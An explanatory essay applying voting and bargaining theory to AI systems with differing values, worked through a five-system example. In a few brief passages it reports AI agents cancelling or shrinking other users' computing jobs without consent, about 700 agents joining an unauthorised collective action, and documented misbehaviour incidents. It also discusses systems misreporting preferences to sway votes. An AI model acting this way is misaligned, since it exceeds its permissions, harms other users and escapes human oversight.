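# How a population of AI systems with differing values might settle collective decisions

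## What does it mean for AI systems with different values to decide together?

AI systems decide collectively when several of them, each with its own aims, arrive at one outcome that holds for all of them. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write and reason. Many now also work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with little supervision. A system's values are the priorities that show in its choices when two worthwhile things conflict. A system can have values in this sense whether or not it has feelings or an inner life.

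When AI systems with different values must settle on one answer, the result depends on what each system prefers and on the procedure used to combine those preferences. Economists and political scientists have long studied such procedures among people, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work on voting theory and bargaining theory. The main question is whether a minority with better values than the other members moves the decision toward what it prefers, or whether the majority passes what it would have passed anyway.

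### Where systems already decide together

In the simplest case, a panel of several models examines the same matter and returns one verdict. In October 2025 the University of North Carolina's law school seated OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok as the jury in a mock robbery trial. ChatGPT leaned toward conviction at first, Claude argued for acquittal and Grok called itself "torn", according to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025). After several rounds of discussion, all three voted to acquit. Medical researchers have built panels with a more fixed procedure. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), four models each wrote a diagnosis and treatment plan for the same patient, all four then assessed the anonymised answers, and a chair model combined the answers and assessments into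 one answer. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers the public a similar product that sends a query to three leading models and merges their replies, according to the Product Hunt listing *Model Council in Perplexity*.

In other settings, each agent represents a person. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform of the same name, where an agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the user's views and takes part in debates while the user is away. Any agent may propose a statement for the group to adopt. Every agent ranks the proposals, and the platform picks the winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares proposals in pairs. By May 2026, the platform had 159 agents and had hosted 140 deliberations.

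Agents that represent people can also compete for a scarce resource with no rule for dividing it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated groups of 4 to 16 researchers, each with their own agent, who shared an overnight computing budget too small for every job. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 percent of the best attainable value, compared with 64 percent when a single agent served everyone. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

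Large populations of agents may reach a joint outcome without a vote or a meeting. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose separately between services with limited capacity. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each agent saw a different one. In two of the models, the groups with a common number did markedly worse, although individual agents picked each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions. The question became practical in August 2026, when METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board had joined a collective action that nobody had authorised.

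### Why the values differ

Developers choose different characters for their models. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, use "character" for the stable dispositions that shape how a system handles ethically significant situations, such as how obedient, honest or cooperative it is. They argue that AI companies have wide latitude in shaping these dispositions. If AI advances quickly, they write, these companies will in effect be hiring the future workforce for all of humanity, from a range of personalities far more varied than the human one. If several companies use that latitude differently, their systems will have different values when they are later put on a panel together.

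MacAskill and Davidson consider the main objection, which is that competition and users leave developers little real choice over a model's character. Companies have to build what customers, the public and governments will accept, which may push every model toward the same helpful and compliant type. Users can then override much of the remaining character through instructions or further training. MacAskill and Davidson reply that these pressures still leave developers room to choose. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok differ in meaningful ways. Market pressure does little to determine how a model should act in rare events such as a constitutional crisis. What the public expects of AI also depends partly on the systems it meets first, so more than one stable outcome is possible. This reply seems right for present models, though MacAskill and Davidson also expect only a handful of leading companies,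 which may copy one another. Competition could also increase variety, because if it leads companies to sell characters that users can customise, systems will vary from user to user as well as from company to company.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) measured such differences using some 300,000 generated requests that each force a choice between two legitimate values. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve its IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favoured each value, using a scale that Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, wrote for each request. On more than 220,000 requests at least two models disagreed significantly,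 and on more than 70,000 most of the models diverged. The requests were meant to provoke conflict, so these counts do not show how often models would disagree in ordinary use. Models from the same developer often had similar leanings. Claude models prioritised ethical responsibility, Gemini models prioritised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok prioritised efficiency. *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test of political values, picked Grok-4.1 as an outlier, tuned for more assertive and "anti-woke" answers.

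Differences between AI systems can decide who wins a dispute. Three members of Kleros, a dispute-resolution platform with an interest in the subject, tested this in the Wolters Kluwer article *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. They gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 the same 99 customer complaints against a cryptocurrency exchange, with identical instructions. ChatGPT found for the customer in 3 cases and Claude in 14. The next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, decided 11 of the 99 cases differently from Opus 4.7, and 10 of those changes favoured the company.

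Users and operators add further differences between AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents can come into conflict when their users' interests diverge, even if each agent serves its own user faithfully. Instructions can also change a model's broader priorities. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to make three models adopt an unfamiliar ranking of five moral values. A plain instruction put an average of 1.3 of the five values in the intended place. Building the ranking into a "skill", guidance embedded in the software through which the agent works, put 3.7 in the intended place in the best case for each model.

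Training can also go wrong. Zhang and colleagues looked at answers in which one model differed from at least nine of the other eleven, and found clear cases of misalignment, or behaviour at odds with what the developer intended, among all the models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies and wants investigators to establish the motives behind the worst ones and how training produced those motives. Until that is done, it will be unclear whether faulty training mostly makes models differ or mostly gives them the same fault.

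There is also evidence that different models have similar values. Dong and colleagues tested 14 models on tasks that set values against each other, and found that care or loyalty came first for 11 of them. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), ten models from nine developers made 29,134 choices between morally loaded acts; authority scored highest in eight models and sanctity lowest in all ten. These rankings conflict, because Dong and colleagues found authority or purity in last place for 10 of their 14 models. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the method of testing, but within each test the models' rankings were similar. On Habermolt, too, opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than opinions that followed an interview on the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened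 with the same phrase, though they represented different people.

A plausible reading is that current models agree on general priorities but disagree on particular hard choices. A group of models from different brands may therefore be more uniform than it looks. If all its members share the same bias, no minority in the group has better values.

Combining human preferences to train a single model is a separate problem. In that problem, people disagree, and a developer merges their judgements before or during training to produce one system with one set of values. In the cases above, the systems already exist with different values, and they disagree when they have to act together. Even if each developer perfectly combined the preferences of its own customers, there would still be several systems with different values.

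### Voting, bargaining and converging

AI systems with different values can reach a single outcome in three ways. In a vote, each member states a choice and a fixed rule turns the choices into a result, even if the losers dislike it. In a bargain, members trade concessions, and what each can obtain depends on how well it would do if the talks failed. In convergence through mutual influence, members see what the others say or do and adjust until their choices match, without voting or negotiating terms.

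Working procedures mix these. The mock jurors reached agreement through discussion and then gave a verdict. Habermolt's agents vote by ranking options, which they also write. On the ophthalmology councils, the model serving as chair weighs the members' answers and writes the final one, so it has more influence than an ordinary voter.

The procedure can change the result even when the members and the evidence stay the same. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models settle 1,189 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events, whose outcomes were already known. When the models answered separately and their votes were weighted by confidence, the group was right 83.4 percent of the time, about one point better than the best single model. When the models debated to a consensus, accuracy fell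 to about 76 percent, below each of the three alone, because models with correct answers switched to the wrong answers of confident models. These were questions of fact, so separate evidence is needed to show whether debate wears down a minority's values in the same way.

### Five systems and one budget

For example, five AI systems might share a computing budget and have to decide what percentage of it to spend on checking their work, with the rest going to new work. Deciding alone, A would spend 10 percent on checking, B 20, C 30, D 60 and E 90. Each system likes an outcome less the further it is from its own figure.

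MacAskill and Davidson mention a very similar decision about how AI companies divide computing power between alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) and research on new capabilities. They include it in the case against their own view because humans will make the final choice and an AI adviser can only nudge them. In the example here, humans have therefore left the decision to the five systems.

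- Ideal point: the outcome a system would choose if it decided alone. D's ideal point is 60.
- Status quo: what happens if the group agrees on nothing. If the systems already spend 10 percent on checking, A gets its way whenever the talks fail. If they already spend 90, E does.
- Decision rule: how many votes, and whose, a proposal needs in order to pass. Majority rule requires three of the five, and unanimity requires all of them.
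- Coalition: members that agree to support the same proposal. Under majority rule A, B and C can pass any figure on which they agree.
- Moderate: to move the group's decision toward one's own ideal point without controlling it. Suppose the group takes the average of its members' ideal points. Without E the average is 30 and with E it is 42, so E moderates the decision by 12 points.
- Override: to take a decision that leaves the minority no better off than if it had been absent. If A, B and C pass 20 percent, and would have passed 20 percent without E in the group, they override E.

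The last two terms depend on what the group would have decided if it had never contained the minority. E could lose a vote without being overridden if the majority had raised its figure beforehand to win D's support against E. A member could also get the result it wanted without having influenced it. Claude opened the mock jury's discussion in favour of acquittal and the jury acquitted, but nobody reran the trial without Claude to see whether the verdict would change.

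The example stipulates that E has the better values, meaning that E's ideal point lies closest to a standard that someone outside the group has set. The other four need not accept that standard, and a person who considered heavy checking a waste could just as well stipulate that A has the better values. Real panels raise the same difficulty. Human jurors also ruled on the complaints against the cryptocurrency exchange. Claude Opus 4.7 found for the customer 14 times and ChatGPT 5.5 did so three times, and Claude's findings were closer to the jurors' results. That counts in favour of Claude's values only for someone who thinks the jurors were right.

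The group's decision rule does not depend on the stipulation. A vote for 90 percent counts once whether it comes from sound judgement or a fault in training, and the other four systems may be unable to tell which. A rule that gave E extra weight for being in the minority would give the same weight to a system that wanted no checking at all, if that system were in the minority. E can still argue its case and may persuade the others, but a system with worse values could also persuade them if it argued equally well.

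## In a vote on one issue, whose view wins?

If argument changes no one's mind, the five systems can vote. Suppose they decide by simple majority and any of them may propose a figure. The group will then spend 30 percent on checking, which is C's ideal point. C is the median member because two systems want less checking and two want more. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, proved in 1948 that under certain conditions the median member's ideal point defeats every alternative. Economists call this the median voter theorem.

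### Why the median member wins

In *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, Miller (2014) sets out the conditions under which the median member's view wins. The options must lie along a single line. Members must have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has one ideal point and, of any two options on the same side of it, prefers the nearer. The number of members must be odd, and each must vote for the option it prefers. Members must also be free to propose alternatives, since the median member's ideal point cannot win if nobody proposes it.

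To prove this, let m be the median member's ideal point, and suppose someone proposes a higher figure, y. The median member and everyone below it have ideal points at or below m, so y is further above what they want than m is, and they all vote for m. They make up at least (n + 1)/2 of the n members, which is a majority. If y is lower than m, the median member and everyone above it vote for m for the same reason. So m defeats every other figure. In the example, 30 beats 35 because A, B and C vote for it, and 30 beats 25 because C, D and E vote for it.

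E's distance from the others does not affect the result, since the group would choose 30 percent whether E wanted 31 or 100. When members care only about distance, as they do here, the group's choice between any two figures is C's choice, and the other voters "in effect disappear from view", as Miller puts it. E still affects the result by being one of the two members above C. If a system that wanted 10 percent replaced E, the five ideal points would be 10, 10, 20, 30 and 60, and the result would fall to 20. A minority member therefore moderates the decision by shifting the median, and a mild member would shift it as far as an extreme one on the same side. An average, by contrast, would rise less if E wanted less.

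If nobody replaces E, the other four need three votes to pass a proposal, so no proposal could defeat any figure from 20 to 30. If the four would have settled on 20, adding E raises the result by 10 points. If they would have settled on 30 anyway, E gains nothing, and the majority has overridden E.

E can do more by persuading other systems, but only if they cross the median. If E persuaded D to want 90 percent, the result would stay at 30. If it persuaded A or B to want 90, D would become the median member and the result would jump to 60. The jump is large because no system has an ideal point between 30 and 60. Groups that split into two camps have a similar gap in the middle. Miller describes a legislature of 435 members split into clusters of 218 and 217. On a single scale, the median member is at the inner edge of the larger cluster, and if one member switches clusters, the outcome moves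 to the other cluster. Models from the same developer often lean the same way, so panels of AI systems may well form clusters too.

The theorem holds for any voters that meet its conditions, human or artificial, but a given panel may not meet them. A system might consider partial checking a waste and so rank 90 percent first, 0 percent second and 40 percent last. Its preferences would then have two peaks, and a group that includes it might have no figure that defeats all the others.

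### When one member writes the proposal

Many groups do not let proposals compete openly. On the ophthalmology councils, for instance, one model writes the final answer. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied what happens when a single agenda setter makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Their typical setter is a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget. Voters must accept the superintendent's figure or fall back on a status quo set by law. The median voter would prefer a better offer but cannot get one by holding out.

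What the setter can get depends on where each member becomes indifferent between the proposal and the status quo. A member with ideal point i accepts any figure at least as close to i as the status quo, q, is. The furthest figure from q that it will accept is therefore 2i − q, which is as far from i as q is, but on the other side. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent member votes yes. This assumption makes little difference to the result, because the setter could always make the offer slightly more attractive.

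| System | Ideal point | Accepts if the status quo is 5 | Accepts if the status quo is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 to 15 | 0 to 50 |
| B | 20 | 5 to 35 | 0 to 50 |
| C | 30 | 5 to 55 | 10 to 50 |
| D | 60 | 5 to 100 | 50 to 70 |
| E | 90 | 5 to 100 | 50 to 100 |

Suppose the systems now spend 5 percent on checking and only E may make a proposal. Under majority rule, E needs two more votes. D will accept anything E might offer, so C is pivotal. C's ideal point is 25 points from both 5 and 55, so E can get 55. If the rule requires four votes, B becomes pivotal. B's ideal point is 15 points from both 5 and 35, so E can get 35. Under unanimity, E also needs A's vote. A is indifferent between 5 and 15, so E can get only 15.

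Sole control of the proposal therefore gives E 25 points more than open competition under the same majority rule. The more C dislikes the status quo, the more E can get. With a status quo of 0, E could get 60, and with a status quo of 20 it could get only 40. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that most voters may be better off if the setter can impose some spending without a vote. If E could spend 25 percent on checking without a vote, C would reject anything above 35, and A, B and C would all prefer 35 to 55. The same reasoning made Romer and Rosenthal doubt "zero-base" budgeting, a reform then before the US Congress that would have made programmes justify their budgets from nothing. An agency that controls the proposal can ask for more when the alternative is no service at all.

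Now suppose the systems already spend 50 percent on checking and A makes the proposal. Under majority rule C is again pivotal. Both 10 and 50 are 20 points from C's ideal point, so C accepts 10 and A gets exactly what it wants. If the rule requires four votes, A also needs D, which rejects every figure below 50, so spending stays at 50 percent.

A proposer can affect the outcome even if it cannot improve on the status quo. With a status quo of 50 and majority rule, E cannot raise the figure, because C rejects any increase. But if only E may propose, it can decline to propose a cut, which keeps the figure at 50 instead of letting it fall to 30. With the same members' values and the same number of votes required, the result would be 10 if only A could propose, 20 if only B could, 30 if only C could, and 50 if only D or only E could.

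These figures hold only if there is a single vote and the setter knows what everyone will accept. If C expected a second round, it might reject 55 and wait for something closer to 30. The pivotal member may also be someone other than the median. In an example about replacing a bridge, Romer and Rosenthal gave three voters lopsided preferences, and which voter was pivotal changed several times as the old bridge improved. A setter facing AI systems would need to know each one's ideal point and how steeply its preferences fall on either side.

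### What a veto protects

With four votes required, a status quo of 50 survives whoever makes the proposal, because any cut needs D's consent and any increase needs B's. The same is true of every status quo from 20 to 60. Political scientists call the range of status quos that no proposal can replace the gridlock interval. Miller gives the general rule that if a proposal needs k votes out of n, the interval runs between the members who are n − k places in from each end. In the example, the interval contains only 30 under majority rule, runs from 20 to 60 when four votes are needed, and runs from 10 to 90 under unanimity.

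The idea is best known from the study of the US Congress. Three-fifths of the Senate must agree to end a filibuster, in which opponents prolong debate to prevent a vote, and two-thirds of each chamber must agree to override a presidential veto. Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* that the pivotal vote on a bill is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority. His theory explains gridlock even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

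The distance between the status quo and the interval determines how much can change. In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, lecture slides on Krehbiel's model, Magazinnik notes that a more extreme status quo allows a larger shift, while a moderate one is hard to move. In the example, suppose four votes are needed and C makes the proposal. From a status quo of 5, C can get its full 30, since B would accept anything up to 35. From 15, C can get only 25. From 20, C can get no change, because B already has what it wants.

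Some groups give particular members a veto instead of raising the number of votes required. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defined veto players as individuals or bodies whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Change becomes harder as veto players multiply and as their positions move apart. But *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) showed that a new veto player has no effect if its position lies between those of existing ones. Suppose any change needs the consent of A and C. No status quo from 10 to 30 can then be changed, and giving B a veto as well makes no difference, because B would accept any move that A and C both accept. A group could therefore give vetoes to dozens of such moderate systems without making any decision harder to change. Giving a veto to an outlier such as E, however, would extend that range to 90, which is most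 of the scale.

If E has the better values, as stipulated, more checking is better. When the status quo is 50 and the rule requires four votes, D's refusal stops A from cutting checking to 10. When the status quo is 20, the same rule lets B block an increase that C, D and E all want. The veto therefore protects the status quo whether it is good or bad. Tsebelis observes that in political systems generally, people who like the status quo will like stability, and people who dislike it will want change. He calls this a tautology and says people often ignore it. A minority with better values should therefore want a veto where the group already behaves well, but it has more to gain from a low threshold and the right to propose where the group behaves badly. Later sections consider whether any rule can give it all of these powers without also giving them to a minority with worse values.

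### Several issues at once

Most real decisions involve more than one scale. Suppose the five systems must also decide what percentage of their new work to devote to medicine. A wants 50 percent, B 90, C 10, D 80 and E 30. A package now consists of one figure for checking and one for medicine, and each system prefers packages closer to its own ideal pair, measured in a straight line with both issues counting equally. If the group votes on the issues separately, the median wins on each, giving 30 percent for checking and 50 percent for medicine.

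This result is stable only if nobody may propose changing both figures at once. B, D and E prefer 40 and 60 to it. A, C and E prefer 35 and 40 to that, and A, B and D prefer the original 30 and 50 to 35 and 40. The majority preferences form a cycle, although each system's own preferences are consistent.

In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when a package can escape such cycles. As Miller states the condition for members with distinct ideal points, one member's ideal point must be exactly at the package, and the others must form pairs on opposite sides of it, with each pair on a straight line through it. The votes pulling in any direction are then matched by an equal number pulling the opposite way. This balance is very unlikely to arise by chance, and a small change in one member's ideal point destroys it. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey,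 Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends the requirement to populations so large that they form a continuous spread.

McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that without that balance, and under weak assumptions about preferences, a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any point to almost any other. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore in principle reach nearly any outcome, including one that every member likes less than some available alternative. In the example, E can reach its own ideal pair in four votes if it alone chooses the proposals and the others vote for whichever package they prefer at each step.

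| Vote | Current package | E's proposal | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 and 50 | 55 and 75 | B, D, E |
| 2 | 55 and 75 | 45 and 15 | A, C, E |
| 3 | 45 and 15 | 0 and 80 | A, B, D |
| 4 | 0 and 80 | 90 and 30 | C, D, E |

Each proposal wins by three votes to two. Yet A, B, C and D all prefer the original package to the final one, and they would restore it if any of them could call another vote. In the third vote, E proposes abolishing checking because it needs that package as a stepping stone, but votes against it. If the meeting ended there, E would have brought about almost the opposite of what it wanted. With the same powers, A could lead the group toward its own ideal pair instead.

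Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, argue that setters rarely have this much freedom. To have it, a setter must know everyone's preferences, and voters must back any new package they prefer, even slightly, without looking ahead to later votes. If the last vote must be against the original status quo, as British and American parliamentary procedure normally requires, the setter can win only with a package that beats the status quo directly. E could still gain under this rule, because C, D and E all prefer 58 and 38 to the starting package, and that offer nearly doubles spending on checking. If checking were the only issue, with a status quo of 30, E could not raise spending at all.

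The spread of members' ideal points also limits the setter. Feld and his co-authors measure it with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the members in half. One vote can move the outcome away from the centre of the yolk by at most twice the circle's radius, so if the yolk is small, the setter needs a long series of votes that swing back and forth to reach an extreme outcome. Moving it toward the centre is easy. Miller reports simulations in which the radius for several hundred randomly placed voters was about a quarter of its size in most small groups. Clusters of voters can make the yolk much larger and push it toward the majority's side. A setter would therefore find it fairly hard to manipulate a large population of AI systems with varied values, and easier to manipulate a panel of five or a large population built from a few models.

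Setters may also find AI systems easier to predict than people. *Agenda manipulation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, doubts that committee members have preferences as simple as the theorems assume and suggests that the results may apply better to machines. A setter with access to the voting models could test each proposal on copies of them first. Voters with the same access could work out where the agenda led and reject the early proposals, provided they knew which ones would follow. But *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that theorists who expected strategic voting to limit the setter's power had considered only one type of agenda. The setter has more influence under the other types that ordinary parliamentary practice allows.

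Requiring more votes reduces the cycling. With m issues, there is always an unbeatable package if a proposal needs more than m/(m + 1) of the votes. Miller credits this result to the economist Joseph Greenberg. Four votes out of five are enough for two or three issues, but four issues require unanimity for the guarantee. A four-vote rule would have stopped E at its first proposal. In *Aggregation and Social Choice*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) found that, under certain conditions on the voters' preferences, a lower threshold of 64 percent is enough for any number of issues. The unbeatable package in their theorem is the mean voter's ideal point, so a member's distance from the others again affects the outcome. But a higher threshold also lets a minority keep a wider range of bad packages in place.

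### Arrow and Gibbard–Satterthwaite

Cycles are one instance of a more general difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest requirements. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how members rank those two. No single member may dictate the result. So no ranking procedure that meets them can give a group of AI systems coherent values in every case. On Habermolt, for example, adding a statement that does not win can still change which of the others wins. Arrow's theorem does not imply that every vote will cycle or that all rules are equally bad. When preferences are single-peaked on one scale, as in the checking example, majority rule meets all three requirements.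 The theorem also does not cover methods that use the strength of preferences as well as their order.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related result. If a voting rule involves no chance and picks one winner from three or more possible outcomes, whatever rankings the members submit, then either one member dictates the winner or, in some situations, a member can do better by misreporting its preferences. A group of AI systems therefore cannot assume that votes reveal its members' values, especially if the members can predict one another. The theorem does not show that such opportunities are common or easy to find, and some rules again avoid the problem when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose each system reports an ideal point on checking and the group adopts the median. E gains nothing by reporting 100 instead of 90, and a report below 30 could only lower the result.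 If the group adopted the average instead, E could raise it from 42 to 44 by reporting 100, and C could lower it to 36 by reporting 0.

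## Why do majority coalitions form, and whom do they leave out?

So far each system has voted for whichever option it prefers, but systems can also form a coalition and agree in advance how to vote. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the American political scientist William Riker argued that winning coalitions will be no larger than they need to be.

### Just enough votes

Riker's argument applies to pure conflict, in which the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. As Damiani (2026) explains in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, Riker built on the game theory founded by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If each member can limit its own loss to g, a coalition of p members out of n can win at most (n − p)g. With five members, a coalition of three can win up to 2g and a coalition of four only g. A coalition of all five can win nothing, because no one is left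 to lose. An unnecessary partner therefore reduces the winnings and also expects a share of them.

Riker concluded that rational, fully informed members who can pay one another for support will form only minimal winning coalitions. He made a looser claim about real politics, that people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger". A coalition that is unsure of its members' votes may therefore include a few more members than it needs. Riker's analysis relied on an assumption of pure conflict, which the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock thought fairly rare in politics. Martin Shubik, the game theorist who reviewed Riker's manuscript, also criticised this reliance but thought much of the analysis would hold without the assumption.

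Five systems can form ten different coalitions of three, and Riker's principle does not determine which one will form. Robert Axelrod, another political scientist, proposed in 1970 that members prefer partners whose goals conflict little with their own. He expected coalitions to have no gaps along the policy scale and to lose their majority if any member left. Only three coalitions on the checking scale fit this description. A, B and C span 20 points, B, C and D span 40, and C, D and E span 60. C belongs to all three, while E belongs only to the one with the most internal disagreement. E's distance from the others makes it the system they are most likely to leave out, even if its values are better than theirs.

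Axelrod tested his idea on 17 Italian cabinets. Ten were of the type he expected, while he calculated that chance would have produced fewer than one. Those ten lasted 14 months on average, and the other seven lasted 8. *Evaluating Conflict of Interest Theory* (1984) points out that his calculation of the chance result wrongly gave every party equal weight. In a wider test on western European cabinets from 1945 to 1980, no single country showed a statistically significant link between this type of coalition and how long a cabinet lasted. The Italian cabinets suggest that parties look for partners nearby, but there is little sign that such partnerships generally last longer.

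Whether two partners are close also depends on which issues the scale measures. Italy's governing coalition of 2018 looked puzzling on a left–right scale, but *Faraway so close* shows that it makes sense once a second scale covers immigration, the European Union and social conservatism. Two AI systems that are far apart on checking could likewise form a coalition because they agree on another issue.

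### The price of a vote

In 1989 David Baron and John Ferejohn worked out how a minimal winning coalition would form under a specific procedure, which Agranov's survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) describes. A group of n members must divide a fixed amount, such as 100 units of computing time, and each member cares only about its own share. One member, drawn at random with equal chances, proposes a division. The group votes on it immediately, without amendments, which economists call a closed rule. If a majority accepts, the game ends. Otherwise the amount shrinks to a fraction d of its previous size, and a new draw picks the next proposer.

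In a large group of patient members, almost any division could result if members could base their behaviour on everything that had happened earlier. Theorists therefore usually assume that members ignore past rounds and treat one another alike. If a proposal fails, the group will divide the remaining amount, d, in the next round. Before the draw, all n members have the same prospects, so each expects d/n and will accept any offer of at least that much.

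The proposer needs (n − 1)/2 votes besides its own, so it offers d/n to that many members, chosen at random, and nothing to the rest. It keeps 1 − d(n − 1)/(2n). With five members and no discounting for delay (d = 1), the shares are 60, 20, 20, 0 and 0 percent, and the proposal passes immediately. The offer of 20 equals a member's average share before the draw, when it has a one-in-five chance of receiving 60, a two-in-five chance of receiving 20 and a two-in-five chance of receiving nothing. A partner accepts 20 even though the proposer keeps 60, because refusing would expose it to that same risk of getting nothing.

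Under unanimity, the proposer must give a share to all n − 1 other members, so it keeps 1 − d(n − 1)/n and leaves nobody out. With five members and d = 1, everyone gets 20 percent.

| Votes needed out of five | Proposer keeps (d = 1) | Each partner gets (d = 1) | Proposer keeps (d = 0.9) | Each partner gets (d = 0.9) | Members with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 20 | 64 | 18 | 2 |
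| 4 | 40 | 20 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

For each additional vote the rule requires, the proposer must give one partner's share to a member who would otherwise get nothing. Losses from delay favour the proposer, since they make everyone else accept less. AI systems that negotiate in seconds would lose almost nothing by waiting, but under majority rule the proposer would still get three times as much as each partner.

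In this model, chance alone decides who gets nothing. A and E each have a two-in-five chance of getting nothing, whatever their values, because the members are dividing time and don't care how the others use it.

### When members also care about the policy

When members care about the policy as well as their shares, a proposer can win votes by offering concessions on either. Suppose C proposes a level of checking and a division of 100 units of spare computing time, and the systems decide on both in a single majority vote. If the proposal fails, each system gets 20 units and the level of checking stays the same. A, B, C and D would each give up half a unit of computing time to bring checking one point closer to their ideal points. E cares more about checking and would give up a whole unit.

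If the systems now spend 20 percent on checking, C's best offer is to raise that to 40 percent. This is 20 points closer to what D wants, so D accepts 10 units of time instead of 20. E also gains 20 points and values each one twice as much as D does, so it accepts no time. C keeps the other 90 units. C would prefer 30 percent, but moving from 30 to 40 lets it give away 15 fewer units of time, while the change itself is only as bad for C as losing 5. E helped push checking above the median member's ideal point by giving up its whole share of the time.

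The result is very different if the systems now spend 50 percent on checking. C wants a cut. To support a cut to 30 percent, E would demand 40 units and D would demand 30, while A and B would accept 10 each. C therefore makes its offer to A and B, and it proposes a deeper cut, to 20 percent, because they would then accept 5 units each. Checking falls by 30 points, and E gets no time either.

Strong views therefore make E the easiest partner to win over when the proposer wants to move in E's direction, and the hardest when the proposer wants to move away. If E has the better values, its strong views help it improve a bad status quo but not defend a good one. To do that, it would need a veto or allies.

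Christiansen and co-authors tested a similar combination in 2014 with three-person groups, according to Agranov's survey. The members had different ideal policies, and some groups also had a budget to divide. Theory predicted that groups without a budget would choose the median member's policy. In groups with a budget, it predicted that policy would shift toward one of the extreme members, and that the two extremes would sometimes form a coalition against the median. Average policy shifted as predicted. First proposals also passed much more often when members could pay one another, and the groups were generally better off in total.

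A member that does well when talks fail also needs a better offer before it will agree, which gives proposers a reason to leave it out. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which proposers were more likely to exclude the player with the higher payoff from disagreement. Under unanimity, that higher payoff would raise the player's share, since nothing could pass without its consent. A minority with valuable resources of its own could therefore do worse under majority rule than a minority with none.

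### How people play the game

People broadly follow Baron and Ferejohn's predictions, but they share more than the model predicts. *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021) analysed the data from every majority-rule experiment on the model through 2018. Minimal winning coalitions were the most common kind, proposers claimed more than other members, and most groups agreed without delay. Experience and communication moved results closer to the theory. But after a proposal failed, players retaliated against the proposer and those who had supported it, and fear of this may discourage greedy offers.

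In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg compared majority rule with unanimity. They had 48 Oxford students, half of them under each rule, divide £20 in groups of three, over 15 periods. The money shrank by 10 percent whenever a round ended without agreement. The formulas above predict shares of 70, 30 and 0 percent under majority rule and 40, 30 and 30 percent under unanimity.

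Under majority rule, about half of the proposals in the first period split the money equally among all three members. By the last ten periods, fewer than 15 percent did, and more than three-quarters gave one member nothing. Proposers who left someone out still offered their partner 42 percent on average, well above the predicted 30. Under unanimity, 99 percent of proposers asked for between 31 and 40 percent, and almost every proposal gave each member at least 30.

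That protection came with more failed proposals. In the first round, 87 percent of proposals passed under majority rule and 70 percent under unanimity, partly because three people had to agree instead of two, and partly because each voter was harder to please. When an offer was worth exactly what a member should accept in theory, voters rejected it 64 percent of the time under unanimity and 48 percent under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest that refusing is safer under unanimity because the next proposer cannot leave anyone out. The sample was small, and the gap in passage rates was barely statistically significant.

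*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) reports a later experiment in which proposals failed more often in larger groups under both majority and unanimity rule. Unanimity caused more delay than majority rule in both small and large groups.

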